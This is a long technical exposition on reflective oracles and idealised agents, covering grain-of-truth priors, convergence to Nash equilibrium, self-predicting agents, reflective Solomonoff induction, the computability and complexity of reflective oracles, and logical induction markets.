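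Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if we add tit-for-tat to the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of the last section, suppose a very patient player is nearly certain that its opponent is either g₅ (probability 0.6) or tit-for-tat (0.4). Its best plan is to defect in round 5 and watch what the opponent does in that round. If the opponent defects, it is g₅, and the player keeps defecting. If the opponent cooperates, it is tit-for-tat, and the player returns to cooperation and accepts one round of retaliation. This plan is not in the class, because no grim trigger strategy ever returns to cooperation and tit-for-tat never defects first.

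The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every strategy in it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

For about two decades the known solutions were toy examples like this one, and several theorems suggested that there might be no others. John Nachbar (1997 and 2005) considered repeated games such as Matching Pennies, in which no action is safe to play regardless of what the opponent does. As Wyeth and colleagues restate his result, no class of strategies can have all four of these properties:

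- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, never lead out of the class.
- Purity: for every randomised strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomised strategy gives a probability above some fixed ε.
- Consistency: each player always has a response in the class that is within ε of the best.

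Matching Pennies shows roughly why these clash. Purity provides a deterministic strategy for Even's strategy, and by symmetry Odd's class contains the strategy that always plays the opposite. Even should learn to predict this opponent and then win nearly every round. But in each round Even's own strategy picks the losing side with probability above ε, so it isn't a good enough response.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each player's payoffs. A rational player randomises only if its two actions look exactly equally good, and after this change they almost surely don't, so the players choose deterministically. If they could predict each other, one would exploit the other. At least one player is therefore failing to predict its opponent or failing to act on its predictions.

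### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues gave the first solution for a large class of strategies, and Wyeth and colleagues worked it out in full. The class contains every strategy that a coin-flipping program can compute with a fixed reflective oracle. It includes all ordinary computable strategies, and, as the previous section showed, a machine with the oracle can list the whole class.

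A Bayesian player needs a mixture of all these strategies as its belief about an opponent, and the mixture must also be in the class. Let π(h) be the probability that strategy π gives to the actions in a history h, given what the player observed along the way, and let each π have a positive weight w_π. The mixture gives h the probability Σ w_π π(h), so the probability that the next action is a is Σ w_π π(ha) divided by Σ w_π π(h). This is easy to compute if the weights sum to 1 and a program can compute them to any precision. But under the usual simplicity prior, a strategy's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest description, and a program can only approach these weights from below. The program then has no useful bound on the quotient, because it knows the denominator only from below.

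The way around this is a program Q that obtains its own source by quining. Let ζ be Q's completed strategy. Q uses the oracle to estimate ζ(h), and then outputs action a with probability

Σ w_π π(ha) / ζ(h).

Only the numerator is now known from below, so Q can sample from this formula. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the oracle assigns the remainder. Completion never lowers a probability, so ζ(ha) is at least ζ(h) times the fraction above, which gives

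ζ(ha) ≥ Σ w_π π(ha) ≥ w_π π(ha) for every π in the class.

The strategy ζ therefore belongs to the class and dominates it, meaning that for any given member, ζ assigns every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member assigns. There is no regress, because Q makes queries only about the shorter history h and never runs itself.

We must still show that the best response to ζ is also in the class. Because rewards are bounded and discounted, a player can estimate the value of each action to any precision by looking far enough ahead. It then compares two actions with a single query at the threshold 1/2, as in the previous section, and the oracle may randomise if they tie. Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic best response also always exists, but typically no program with the oracle can compute it.

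So each player can use ζ as its belief about every opponent and respond optimally, and the other players' beliefs will still cover its strategy. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that, for every ε > 0, play eventually stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game with probability 1. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually choose each side about half the time.

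This is a better argument for Nash equilibrium than the usual one because it doesn't rely on assuming at the outset that anyone will play it. In an example from Wyeth and colleagues, a player of rock, paper, scissors who has seen mostly rock should play paper, whatever the equilibrium strategy is. The conditions are still demanding, since each player must know its own payoffs, observe every move and use the same oracle as the others. The theorem also doesn't estimate when play will converge. The 2016 paper also required players to know that the others are Bayesian, but according to the later paper this is unnecessary.

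### How the result escapes the impossibility theorems

The class has three of Nachbar's properties but lacks purity. Let T₁, T₂, … be the list of all programs with the oracle, and consider a strategy D for a game with actions 0 and 1. In round t, D asks the oracle whether Tₜ would play 1 with probability above 1/2 at this point, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some Tₜ, and in round t it picks an action that D never picks, so no deterministic strategy in the class can shadow D in every round. D is also on the list, and in the round with its own number it asks the oracle about itself, like the liar machine, and plays each action with probability 1/2.

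Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. A payoff drawn from a continuous distribution is almost surely uncomputable, and the convergence theorem covers only computable payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind the argument also fails, because many programs in the mixture sometimes don't halt, and the oracle can complete them in ways that make two actions look exactly equally good to a player.

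That reply is correct, but a sceptic might still find it unsatisfying. Foster and Young argued that exact ties have probability zero unless something produces them, and here the shared oracle produces them. How much the result explains about real players depends on whether anything in their world also produces exact ties.

### When the players do not know the game

Unlike AIXI, its reflective version can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues let an agent mix over all environments that a program with the oracle can compute, and some of these contain such agents. The agent need not know the payoffs, or even that there are other players. Its prior still contains a grain of truth, but when the game is unknown, this no longer guarantees that play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

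The counterexample is again Matching Pennies. Even repeats heads, heads, tails, and Odd always plays heads, so Even wins 2/3 of the rounds and Odd 1/3. Either could win every round by switching strategy. But each has a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from its routine will lead to zero reward forever. Since the routine earns something, neither ever tries anything else. Each learns to predict what will actually happen but stays wrong about the actions it never tries. The agent in the previous section that took $15 and never learned of the $20 had the same problem.

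Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, forces the agent to explore. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that environment were certainly the real one, and then draws again. It has to keep each draw long enough that later rewards hardly matter. For example, if each round counts for 0.9 times the one before, the first 44 rounds cover 99 per cent of the total weight. Over time, the agent lengthens these stretches to cover a growing share of the total weight.

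If all players do this, then in any computable game with any finite number of players, for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. Limit-computable strategies can achieve this. The guarantee is weaker than when players know each other's strategies, because players with that knowledge can also respond optimally in situations that never arise, while Thompson samplers may stay wrong about them. The method also needs a prior whose weights sum to 1, because otherwise the draw can fail, and the simplicity prior's weights don't sum to 1. Wyeth and colleagues considered using the oracle to complete each weight separately, but it is unclear whether the completed weights would sum to 1.

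### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can be as uncertain about its own future choices as about its opponents'. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its later actions from its current beliefs about its own strategy and picks the best next action given that prediction. An ordinary planner instead works out the best action for every situation it might later face. Practical learning programs resemble Self-AIXI when they distil the results of a computationally intensive search into a quick guess about what they would choose.

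Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's beliefs cover its actual strategy, but they didn't construct an example. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one. The agent uses ζ as its belief about itself, and the oracle picks the best next action from the resulting values. The strategy this produces is oracle-computable, so ζ gives it positive weight. The agent's beliefs about itself are therefore consistent, but this doesn't show that it acts well. The argument that Self-AIXI approaches optimal behaviour also requires a condition on situations the agent doesn't reach, and nobody has shown that any combination of strategies and environments meets it.

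Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas the agents of Meulemans and colleagues have beliefs over whole universes, which are programs that generate both the agent's actions and everything it observes. An agent's own choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do. A simplicity prior encourages this, because a universe with two agents that run similar code has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent expects the copy to match its choice and cooperates, while the causal agents of the previous section defect. It follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

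These agents need a predictor that covers universes in which agents use that same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues construct one, the reflective universal inductor, with its own oracle. They also build a version with an ordinary reflective oracle, and the two versions have different strengths.

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query asks | Whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability above p | Whether the inductor gives a certain next bit a probability above p |
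| Machines it covers | All | Only those that fix a limit on their oracle calls before making any, for each bit of output |
| Priors | Many at once | One, fixed in advance |
| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A fixed number of steps ahead |
| Probability lost when machines never halt | The oracle reassigns it arbitrarily | It stays lost |

A reflective oracle makes predictions about every machine consistent, which is more than a single agent needs. The inductor's oracle guarantees consistency only for one predictor's forecasts. In return, the predictor stays closer to ordinary Solomonoff induction, because no arbitrary completions enter its forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether a given prior determines a unique inductor.

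In any universe in the class, the inductor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Agents with such beliefs converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is approximately the best given its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. The beliefs about correlations match the real ones only under additional conditions.

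### A predictor inside its own class

The same closure is useful for an observer that only predicts. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method behind AIXI's forecasts, mixes all programs that might be generating a sequence of bits, weighting each by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a fellowship project that Wyeth co-mentored, examines the reflective version.

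A predictor is optimal for a class if it belongs to the class and dominates it, as ζ does above. No computable predictor is optimal for the computable hypotheses. Given any computable predictor, a contrarian program can estimate each forecast to within 0.05 and output a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.6. After 100 bits, the predictor has given the sequence a probability below 10⁻²², while the hypothesis that this program is the source gives it probability 1. The same argument applies if the predictor and the program both have access to a deterministic oracle. A more powerful oracle can compute the old class's best predictor, but, as Kusum notes, it also enlarges the class, and it can't compute the best predictor for the larger class.

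With a reflective oracle, the optimal predictor ξ is in the class, and programs with the oracle can compute its forecasts. The contrarian program still exists, but it estimates those forecasts by binary search, using oracle answers that can vary from one run to the next. The program's output is therefore random at some points, so it doesn't produce one fixed sequence that ξ would have to predict.

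Other hypotheses can use ξ's forecasts as an ingredient, and this helps with rules that predict only some of the bits. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern at all. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this rule if somebody chooses the odd bits with an eye to its forecasts, although a normalised version succeeds. For the reflective predictor, consider a hypothesis ν that copies ξ's forecasts for the odd bits and is certain of the rule for the even ones. Since ν is in the class,

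ξ(x) ≥ 2^−(K + C) · ν(x)

for every sequence x, where K is the length of the rule's description and C is a constant. The odd bits contribute the same factors to both sides and cancel. The probabilities that ξ gave to the correct even bits must therefore have a product of at least 2^−(K + C), however long the sequence is. If K + C were 100 bits, ξ could give the correct even bit a probability below 0.9 at most 657 times, ever.

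Kusum proves a more general bound for rules that only confine the probability of the next bit to an interval, which may depend on the bits so far. Let dₜ be the distance between ξ's forecast at step t and the interval. Then for every source that obeys the rule, computable or not,

E[ d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + … ] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2 / 2.

The distances therefore shrink to zero with probability 1, though the bound does not limit how late an error can come. An interval can be a single number, so the theorem also covers rules that give exact probabilities for some of the bits. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the normalised ordinary predictor learns such rules, and that question remains open.

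Hypotheses computable from ξ's forecasts are always in the class. The converse isn't obvious, since two predictors can agree to within a factor of 2 on every sequence and still contain very different information. Kusum therefore builds a modified predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class. It differs from ξ only in the forecast right after the first 0 in a sequence. The number of 1s before that 0 encodes a choice of hypothesis and history, and the modified predictor then forecasts a 1 with probability 1/3 + q/3, where q is the probability that this hypothesis gives to a 1 after that history. Multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers q. Since at most one forecast changes in any sequence, the modified predictor gives every sequence at least a third of the probability that ξ does.

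Recovering a hypothesis this way generally requires forecasts after sequences that never occur. Kusum leaves open whether ξ has the same property without the modification, and whether any optimal predictor in the class lacks that property.

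## What it takes to compute a reflective oracle

The agents and predictors in the last section are ordinary programs except for their calls to a reflective oracle, so the computation needed to run them depends on the computation needed for the oracle. No program can compute a reflective oracle, or even approximate one with a known error, but some can make guesses that converge to one. When only finitely many queries matter, the answers are computable, though they often take a great deal of computation.

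### Why no program can do it

No program can estimate to arbitrary precision, for every query, the probability that a reflective oracle answers 1. If one could, we could write a machine T that obtains its own source by quining, estimates this probability for the query (T, 1/2) to within 1/3, and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T always halts and is deterministic, so a reflective oracle has to answer the query with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell a certain 0 from a certain 1, so T outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which makes that answer wrong. Leike and colleagues remark that an argument like this rules out computable reflective oracles, but they don't write it out.

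A program that flips coins can't replace the oracle either. If it always halted with an answer, a second program could run it on different sequences of coin flips until they covered 99 per cent of the total probability, and so compute each answer's probability to within 1 per cent.

*The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* discusses a much easier task that is still impossible, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the consistent guessing problem. The task is to guess "true" or "false" when given a program M that outputs true, outputs false or runs forever. The guess must match the output if M halts, and either guess is allowed if it doesn't. By the usual diagonal argument, no program can do this for every M. Anyone with a list of approximations to a reflective oracle's answer probabilities could do it by looking up the answer to (M, 1/2) and rounding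 it to 0 or 1, so no program can compute such a list.

Computability theorists call an oracle that can do this a PA oracle, after Peano arithmetic. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* explains that these oracles are equivalent to complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic. Such an extension assigns true or false to every arithmetical sentence without contradicting the axioms or itself. The list of approximations is therefore enough to settle every question in arithmetic consistently, though not always correctly.

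### A search that converges to an oracle

Leike and colleagues nevertheless found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. They number all queries and build a table of answers. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, and each entry is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ that represents the probability of the answer 1.

To test a table, the program runs the machines from its k queries for k steps each, on every possible sequence of coin flips. When a machine calls the oracle, the program answers from the table with a safety margin of 2⁻ᵏ. If the entry is t, the program returns 1 with probability t − 2⁻ᵏ, returns 0 with probability 1 − t − 2⁻ᵏ, and otherwise abandons the run. For example, at stage 3 an entry of 5/8 gives 1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time, and an abandoned run the rest of the time. The program also abandons a run if the machine asks about a query outside the table. The step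 limit and the abandoned runs can only lower the probability of each output, so the program obtains lower bounds on how often each machine outputs 1 and how often it outputs 0.

A table passes the test if it agrees with these bounds. If M outputs 1 with a probability already known to exceed p, the entry for (M, p) must be 1. If M outputs 0 with a probability already known to exceed 1 − p, the entry must be 0. The test finishes in finite time because there are finitely many machines, steps and coin flips.

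To get from stage k to stage k + 1, the program adds an entry for the next query and may change each old entry by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If any table extended this way passes, the program goes on to the next stage. If none does, it returns to the previous stage and tries a different table there.

The search can't run out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists. Rounding that oracle's answers gives a passing table at every stage, and each table extends the one before. Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive. The search is constructive, but the proof that it never fails still depends on the fixed-point theorem from the earlier existence proof.

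Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the program can abandon its choice at a given stage only finitely many times. Eventually it settles on a final table for stage 1, then for stage 2, and so on. Along this final sequence, after stage k an entry can change by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻² + … = 2⁻ᵏ, so every entry converges.

The limit is reflective because the lower bounds rise to the true probabilities. At each stage the machines run for longer, the table covers more queries and the safety margin shrinks. If M outputs 1 with probability above p under the limiting oracle, the lower bound exceeds p from some stage on, and every later table must have a 1 for that query. The 2016 paper used half the margin given above, which allows a lower bound to fall when an entry changes. Wyeth and colleagues prevent this by using the full margin.

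The search also extends to machines with more than two outputs, which requires a stricter test. For each machine and output, the entries must not rise as the threshold p rises, and at most one of them may be strictly between 0 and 1. The cutoffs for the different outputs must also be able to add up to 1. The looser 2016 definition allowed the oracle to randomise over a whole range of thresholds when a machine might not halt, so a binary search could end at different points on different runs.

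### Why there is no rate of convergence

On the final sequence of tables, the error at stage k is at most 2⁻ᵏ, but the program can't determine whether it has reached that sequence. Suppose a program L runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then outputs 0, and an early table contains the entry 1 for the query (L, 1/2). For a very long time, this entry passes every test. Once the tests run L to the end, the entry has to be 0, and small adjustments can't change it from 1 to 0. The search must then go back to the stage where it chose the wrong entry and discard everything built on that choice.

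For any reflective oracle and any method of approximating it, no program can compute how long to wait before the guesses stay within a given distance of the truth. If a program could, it could also estimate the oracle's answers, which the argument about T rules out.

The search is also far too slow to use. Stage k has (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ possible tables, which is more than 10³⁰ for k = 10, and testing ten queries for ten steps is hardly enough to learn anything about interesting machines.

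### Weaker than a halting oracle

The halting problem is also limit-computable, because a machine can output "runs forever" for a program and change its output if the program halts. So it isn't obvious whether a reflective oracle or a halting oracle is more powerful. Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can decide which programs halt if it has to work with every reflective oracle.

The proof applies the argument about T again. Suppose such a machine existed, and give it the limit-computable oracle. A solution to the halting problem makes it possible to compute any limit-computable number to within 1/3, by asking whether a program that searches for a later guess more than 1/3 away from the current one would ever halt. If it wouldn't, the current guess is within 1/3 of the number. A machine could therefore compute the oracle's answer about itself without any randomness, and then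 do the opposite.

The words "every reflective oracle" are necessary. The oracle can give any answer about a machine that loops forever, and Wyeth and colleagues point out that any choice of such answers extends to a full reflective oracle. We could list machines that all loop forever and set the answer about the i-th one to 1 if the i-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A machine with this oracle can decide halting with one query, so by the previous argument the oracle cannot be limit-computable.

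At the other extreme, some reflective oracles are "low", according to a comment on the post about consistent guessing. This means that deciding whether machines with access to the oracle halt is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. The search above suggests why such oracles exist. Its tables form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point, and a program can check each table. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) characterises PA oracles as those that can compute an infinite path through every such binary tree, and the low basis theorem guarantees that each of these trees has a low path. Here a path is a list of approximations to a reflective oracle, so for some reflective oracles even the full list of approximations cannot be used to decide halting.

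### Compared with Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ordinary Solomonoff induction assigns each sequence a probability that is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach it from below. Its forecast for the next bit is a ratio of two such probabilities and is only limit-computable. The reflective predictor's forecasts are also limit-computable, even though its hypotheses include machines that use the predictor.

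AIXI is harder to compute. Meulemans and colleagues, citing Leike and Hutter, note that it is not limit-computable, although a version that comes within ε of the best expected reward is. One difficulty is that AIXI must choose an exactly optimal action, and when two actions tie, approximations to their values may keep changing which one looks better. A reflective agent leaves ties to the oracle, whose answers the search eventually approximates. Leike and colleagues show that in any computable game, players who know each other's strategies have limit-computable optimal strategies.

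So the reflective agent is at a lower level than AIXI. The difference matters little in practice, because neither can be approximated with a known error.

### Finitely many queries as a game

The difficulty changes if we need answers to only n queries. Fallenstein and colleagues consider the case where the machines call the oracle only about other queries in this set, and no machine makes more than B calls. They turn the problem of finding reflective answers into an ordinary game in which every player has two moves, 0 and 1, so any method for finding Nash equilibria also finds the answers.

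The game has one main player for each query (M, p), and the oracle answers 1 with the same probability that this player plays 1. Playing 0 always gives the player a utility of p, while playing 1 gives an expected utility equal to the probability that M outputs 1. In an equilibrium, the player therefore plays 1 for certain if that probability is above p and 0 for certain if it is below p, as reflectivity requires.

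The game must also supply answers to M's own oracle calls. Each call needs an independent random answer, so a main player's single move isn't enough. For example, suppose each answer is 1 with probability x. If M makes the same call twice and outputs 1 only when both answers are 1, it outputs 1 with probability x², which takes two players who each independently play 1 with probability x. Each main player therefore gets B copies. Each copy also gets an auxiliary player, which plays a version of Matching Pennies with it and forces the copy to play 1 with the same probability as the main player. With n main players, nB copies and nB auxiliary players, the game has n(2B + 1) players.

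For the liar machine M = 1 − O(M, 1/2), there is one query and one call, so the game has three players.

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Main | 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if the copy plays 0, and otherwise nothing |
| Copy | 1 if it makes the same move as the auxiliary player, otherwise nothing |
| Auxiliary | 1 if it makes the main player's move and the copy doesn't, otherwise nothing |

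Let x be the probability that the main player plays 1, and y the probability that the copy does. The auxiliary player expects x(1 − y) from playing 1 and (1 − x)y from playing 0, a difference of x − y. If x were larger than y, the auxiliary player would always play 1. The copy would then always play 1 too, making y = 1 and contradicting the assumption. If x were smaller than y, both would always play 0, again a contradiction. So x = y.

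The main player then expects 1 − x from playing 1 and 1/2 from playing 0. As with the liar machine, only x = 1/2 is consistent.

The game grows quickly. Ten queries with up to three calls each require 70 players, who can combine their moves in 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, ways. Writing the game out in full would mean listing 70 payoffs for every combination, but short formulas can replace the list. One can also skip the game and solve for the ten unknown probabilities directly. They must satisfy polynomial equations and inequalities, and known algorithms solve any finite system of these. Reflective answers to such a set of queries are therefore computable, but computing them may take far too long.

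### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Two complexity classes describe this difficulty, one for approximate equilibria and one for exact ones. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the first, PPAD, in 1994. Its standard problem uses a huge network of one-way streets, described by a short program, in which each junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. We are given a junction with a street leading out and none leading in, and have to find another junction with only one street. One must exist, because the route from the first junction can't revisit a junction and must stop somewhere. If the junctions have 100-bit names, following the route could take about 10³⁰ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every network.

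In the mid-2000s, Papadimitriou, Constantinos Daskalakis and Paul Goldberg, followed by Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, showed that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Most theorists therefore doubt that a polynomial-time method exists. The problem is probably not as hard as the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because an equilibrium always exists.

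Exact equilibria can be hard even to write down. Suppose a variation on the liar machine calls the oracle twice on (M, 1/2) and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x², which must equal 1/2 by the same reasoning as before. So x must be 1/√2, or about 0.707, which can't be written exactly as a ratio of whole numbers.

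For problems of this kind, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP, which covers exact fixed points of functions built from arithmetic operations, maximum and minimum. They showed that finding an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players is as hard as any problem in FIXP. Even getting close to an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and finding an exact equilibrium is in PPAD.

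In an approximate equilibrium of the liar's game, players may make any move whose expected payoff is within, say, 0.01 of the best. The copy's probability must then be within 0.01 of the main player's and within 0.01 of 1/2, so the main player may play 1 with probability 0.52. The resulting oracle is no longer strictly reflective, because M outputs 1 with probability 0.48 and the oracle should therefore always answer 0. But the error concerns a machine whose probability is very close to the threshold, where a wrong answer usually does an agent little harm.

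These results apply to bounded oracles because the translation works in both directions. As an earlier section showed, players who each make one call to a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, so a fast general method for answering finite sets of queries would also find equilibria quickly. This limit concerns the worst case. If the machines' calls never lead back to themselves, no fixed point is needed, and one can compute the machines' probabilities one after another, starting with those that make no calls. The hard cases involve circular calls, which are also the reason for using a reflective oracle.

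### Oracles with a limited budget

Another way to make the oracle computable is to limit the machines it has to be accurate about. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* starts by explaining why it doesn't work to include all polynomial-time machines with access to the same oracle, which is that the machines can use the oracle to give each other more time.

Let L be a program that takes extremely long to halt. A machine A with input n runs L for n steps and returns L's output if L has halted. Otherwise it queries the oracle for A's output on input 2ⁿ and returns the answer. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes about n steps, so each run of A is fast relative to its input. If the first input is 10, the next is 1,024, the one after that has 309 digits, and the fourth is far too long to write out. A few calls are enough to find the output of any program that halts. An oracle that could do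 this would solve the consistent guessing problem, so it can't be computable.

As a remedy, the post limits running time and query length. The size of the original input sets the limit, which stays the same for every machine further down the chain of calls. If a machine exceeds the limit, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many queries then remain, so they should have consistent answers that a program can find.

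Such an oracle is still powerful. A machine can carry out a long calculation that needs little memory by running a few steps and then querying the oracle about a second machine that continues from there, with its starting state included in the query. The second machine does the same with a third, and so on. Each machine stays within the budget, but together they can run for an exponentially long time. The oracle also speeds up searches. A machine can generate a random string of m bits and output 1 if the string solves a given problem. If a solution exists, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ, so a single query with the threshold 2⁻ᵐ⁻¹ reveals whether there is one.

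With a polynomial budget, the first trick covers PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE also appears in research on computers that could send information back in time, described in *Stuff That's Happened* (Aaronson, 2016). Whatever enters the time loop must match what comes out, so finding a consistent state means finding a fixed point of a superoperator, the quantum counterpart of a rule that updates a probability distribution. Aaronson and John Watrous showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete for bounded superoperators, and a later paper showed that it is as hard as the halting problem for unbounded ones. Reflective oracles also go from computable to uncomputable when the bound is removed, but some are still weaker than a halting oracle.

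The oracle's guarantees don't cover machines that exceed its budget. An agent that uses such an oracle can reason about opponents with the same limits, but it may be wrong about one that computes for longer. The theory is also unfinished. The post presents theorems worked out in about two hours, and a commenter found the existence proof not rigorous, though likely repairable, and asked for an upper bound on what these oracles can compute. Even a computable oracle can still be impractical to compute. A limit of 100 bits per query allows about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible queries, and any that refer to each other in a circle need mutually consistent answers.

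## Logical induction and the cost of its daily prices

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, such as "this program outputs 7", before anybody has proved or refuted them. A program can compute all of these probabilities, but they may be poor for a very long time before they become good. A reflective oracle answers different questions, and its answers are correct from the start, but no program can compute them all.

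Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about what follows from axioms one is certain of. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If a particular digit of π is 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply it, so anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit, even without calculating it. This rule is usually defended by arguing that a reasoner who breaks it would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can offer such a book just by knowing one theorem that the reasoner doesn't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore protects the reasoner only against betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can produce.

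### Shares in mathematical sentences

Each sentence φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the market posts a price between 0 and 1 at which traders can buy or sell the share. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner behind the market gives φ a probability of 75 per cent.

The market gets its information from a deductive process, a program that releases a growing finite set of sentences. On day n, the standard example releases all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process never settles some sentences, so the definition needs a way to value shares that may never pay out. It uses worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything released so far true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contain contradictions that the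 released theorems don't yet rule out, such as a digit of π being both even and odd.

A trader supplies a strategy for each day. The strategy lists sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares of each to buy, where a negative number means selling. The formulas may use today's and earlier prices, and combine them by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers no smaller than 1. These operations are continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly. A trader is efficient if a program can output its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

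On each day, a trader's cash and shares have a value in every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader can lose at most $9.50 before then. From day 20 on, every plausible world values all the trader's shares at $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market.

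A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A trader can exploit the market even if it never collects its winnings. Suppose the price of a sentence that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute sank towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but in some plausible world every share pays out, so its possible winnings have no upper bound. This counts as exploitation, so the price can't sink to zero.

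### What an unexploitable market learns

If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one, and make at least 20 cents on each swing without holding more than one share. So every price converges. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that arithmetic refutes.

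A program could do this much by pricing everything at 0 and changing a price to 1 when it finds a proof. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs are found. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no single proof covers every input. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it might take 2ⁿ days. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n still converges to 1 as n grows. If these prices kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof, and make at least 10 cents.

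When no efficient method can predict a sequence, the prices converge to the frequency of each outcome. For example, if no efficient method predicts very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays there until the market has the resources to compute the digit.

A related property is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims it gives an 80 per cent probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. If only 70 per cent of the sentences priced around 80 cents were true, a trader could earn about 10 cents per sentence on average by selling them. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the sentences in an efficient sequence whose prices fall in a given range, and prove that if the proportion of true ones converges, its limit lies in that range. The sentences must be decidable. The edges of the range must also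 be slightly blurred, because a trader can't react to a sharp cutoff.

The proportion need not converge. In one of the paper's examples, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All sentences in a cluster are true or false together, depending on one unpredictable digit of π, so 50 cents is the right price for each new cluster. But if the cluster of a billion sentences turns out to be true, at least 90 per cent of all sentences so far are true, and the forecasts look badly calibrated. The next cluster may reverse this. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes arbitrarily close to the right range infinitely often. A stronger result, that the average difference between price and truth converges to zero, holds if an efficient program can find out how earlier sentences turned out before the market has to price the next.

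Calibration is a weak property by itself. *Logical Induction* notes that a forecaster can cheat by giving 80 per cent to claims it is sure of, to make up for wrong guesses elsewhere.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The proof that logical inductors exist gives an explicit program for building one. Each day, the program limits how much each trader can lose, combines the traders into one large order, and looks for prices at which that order can't make a significant profit.

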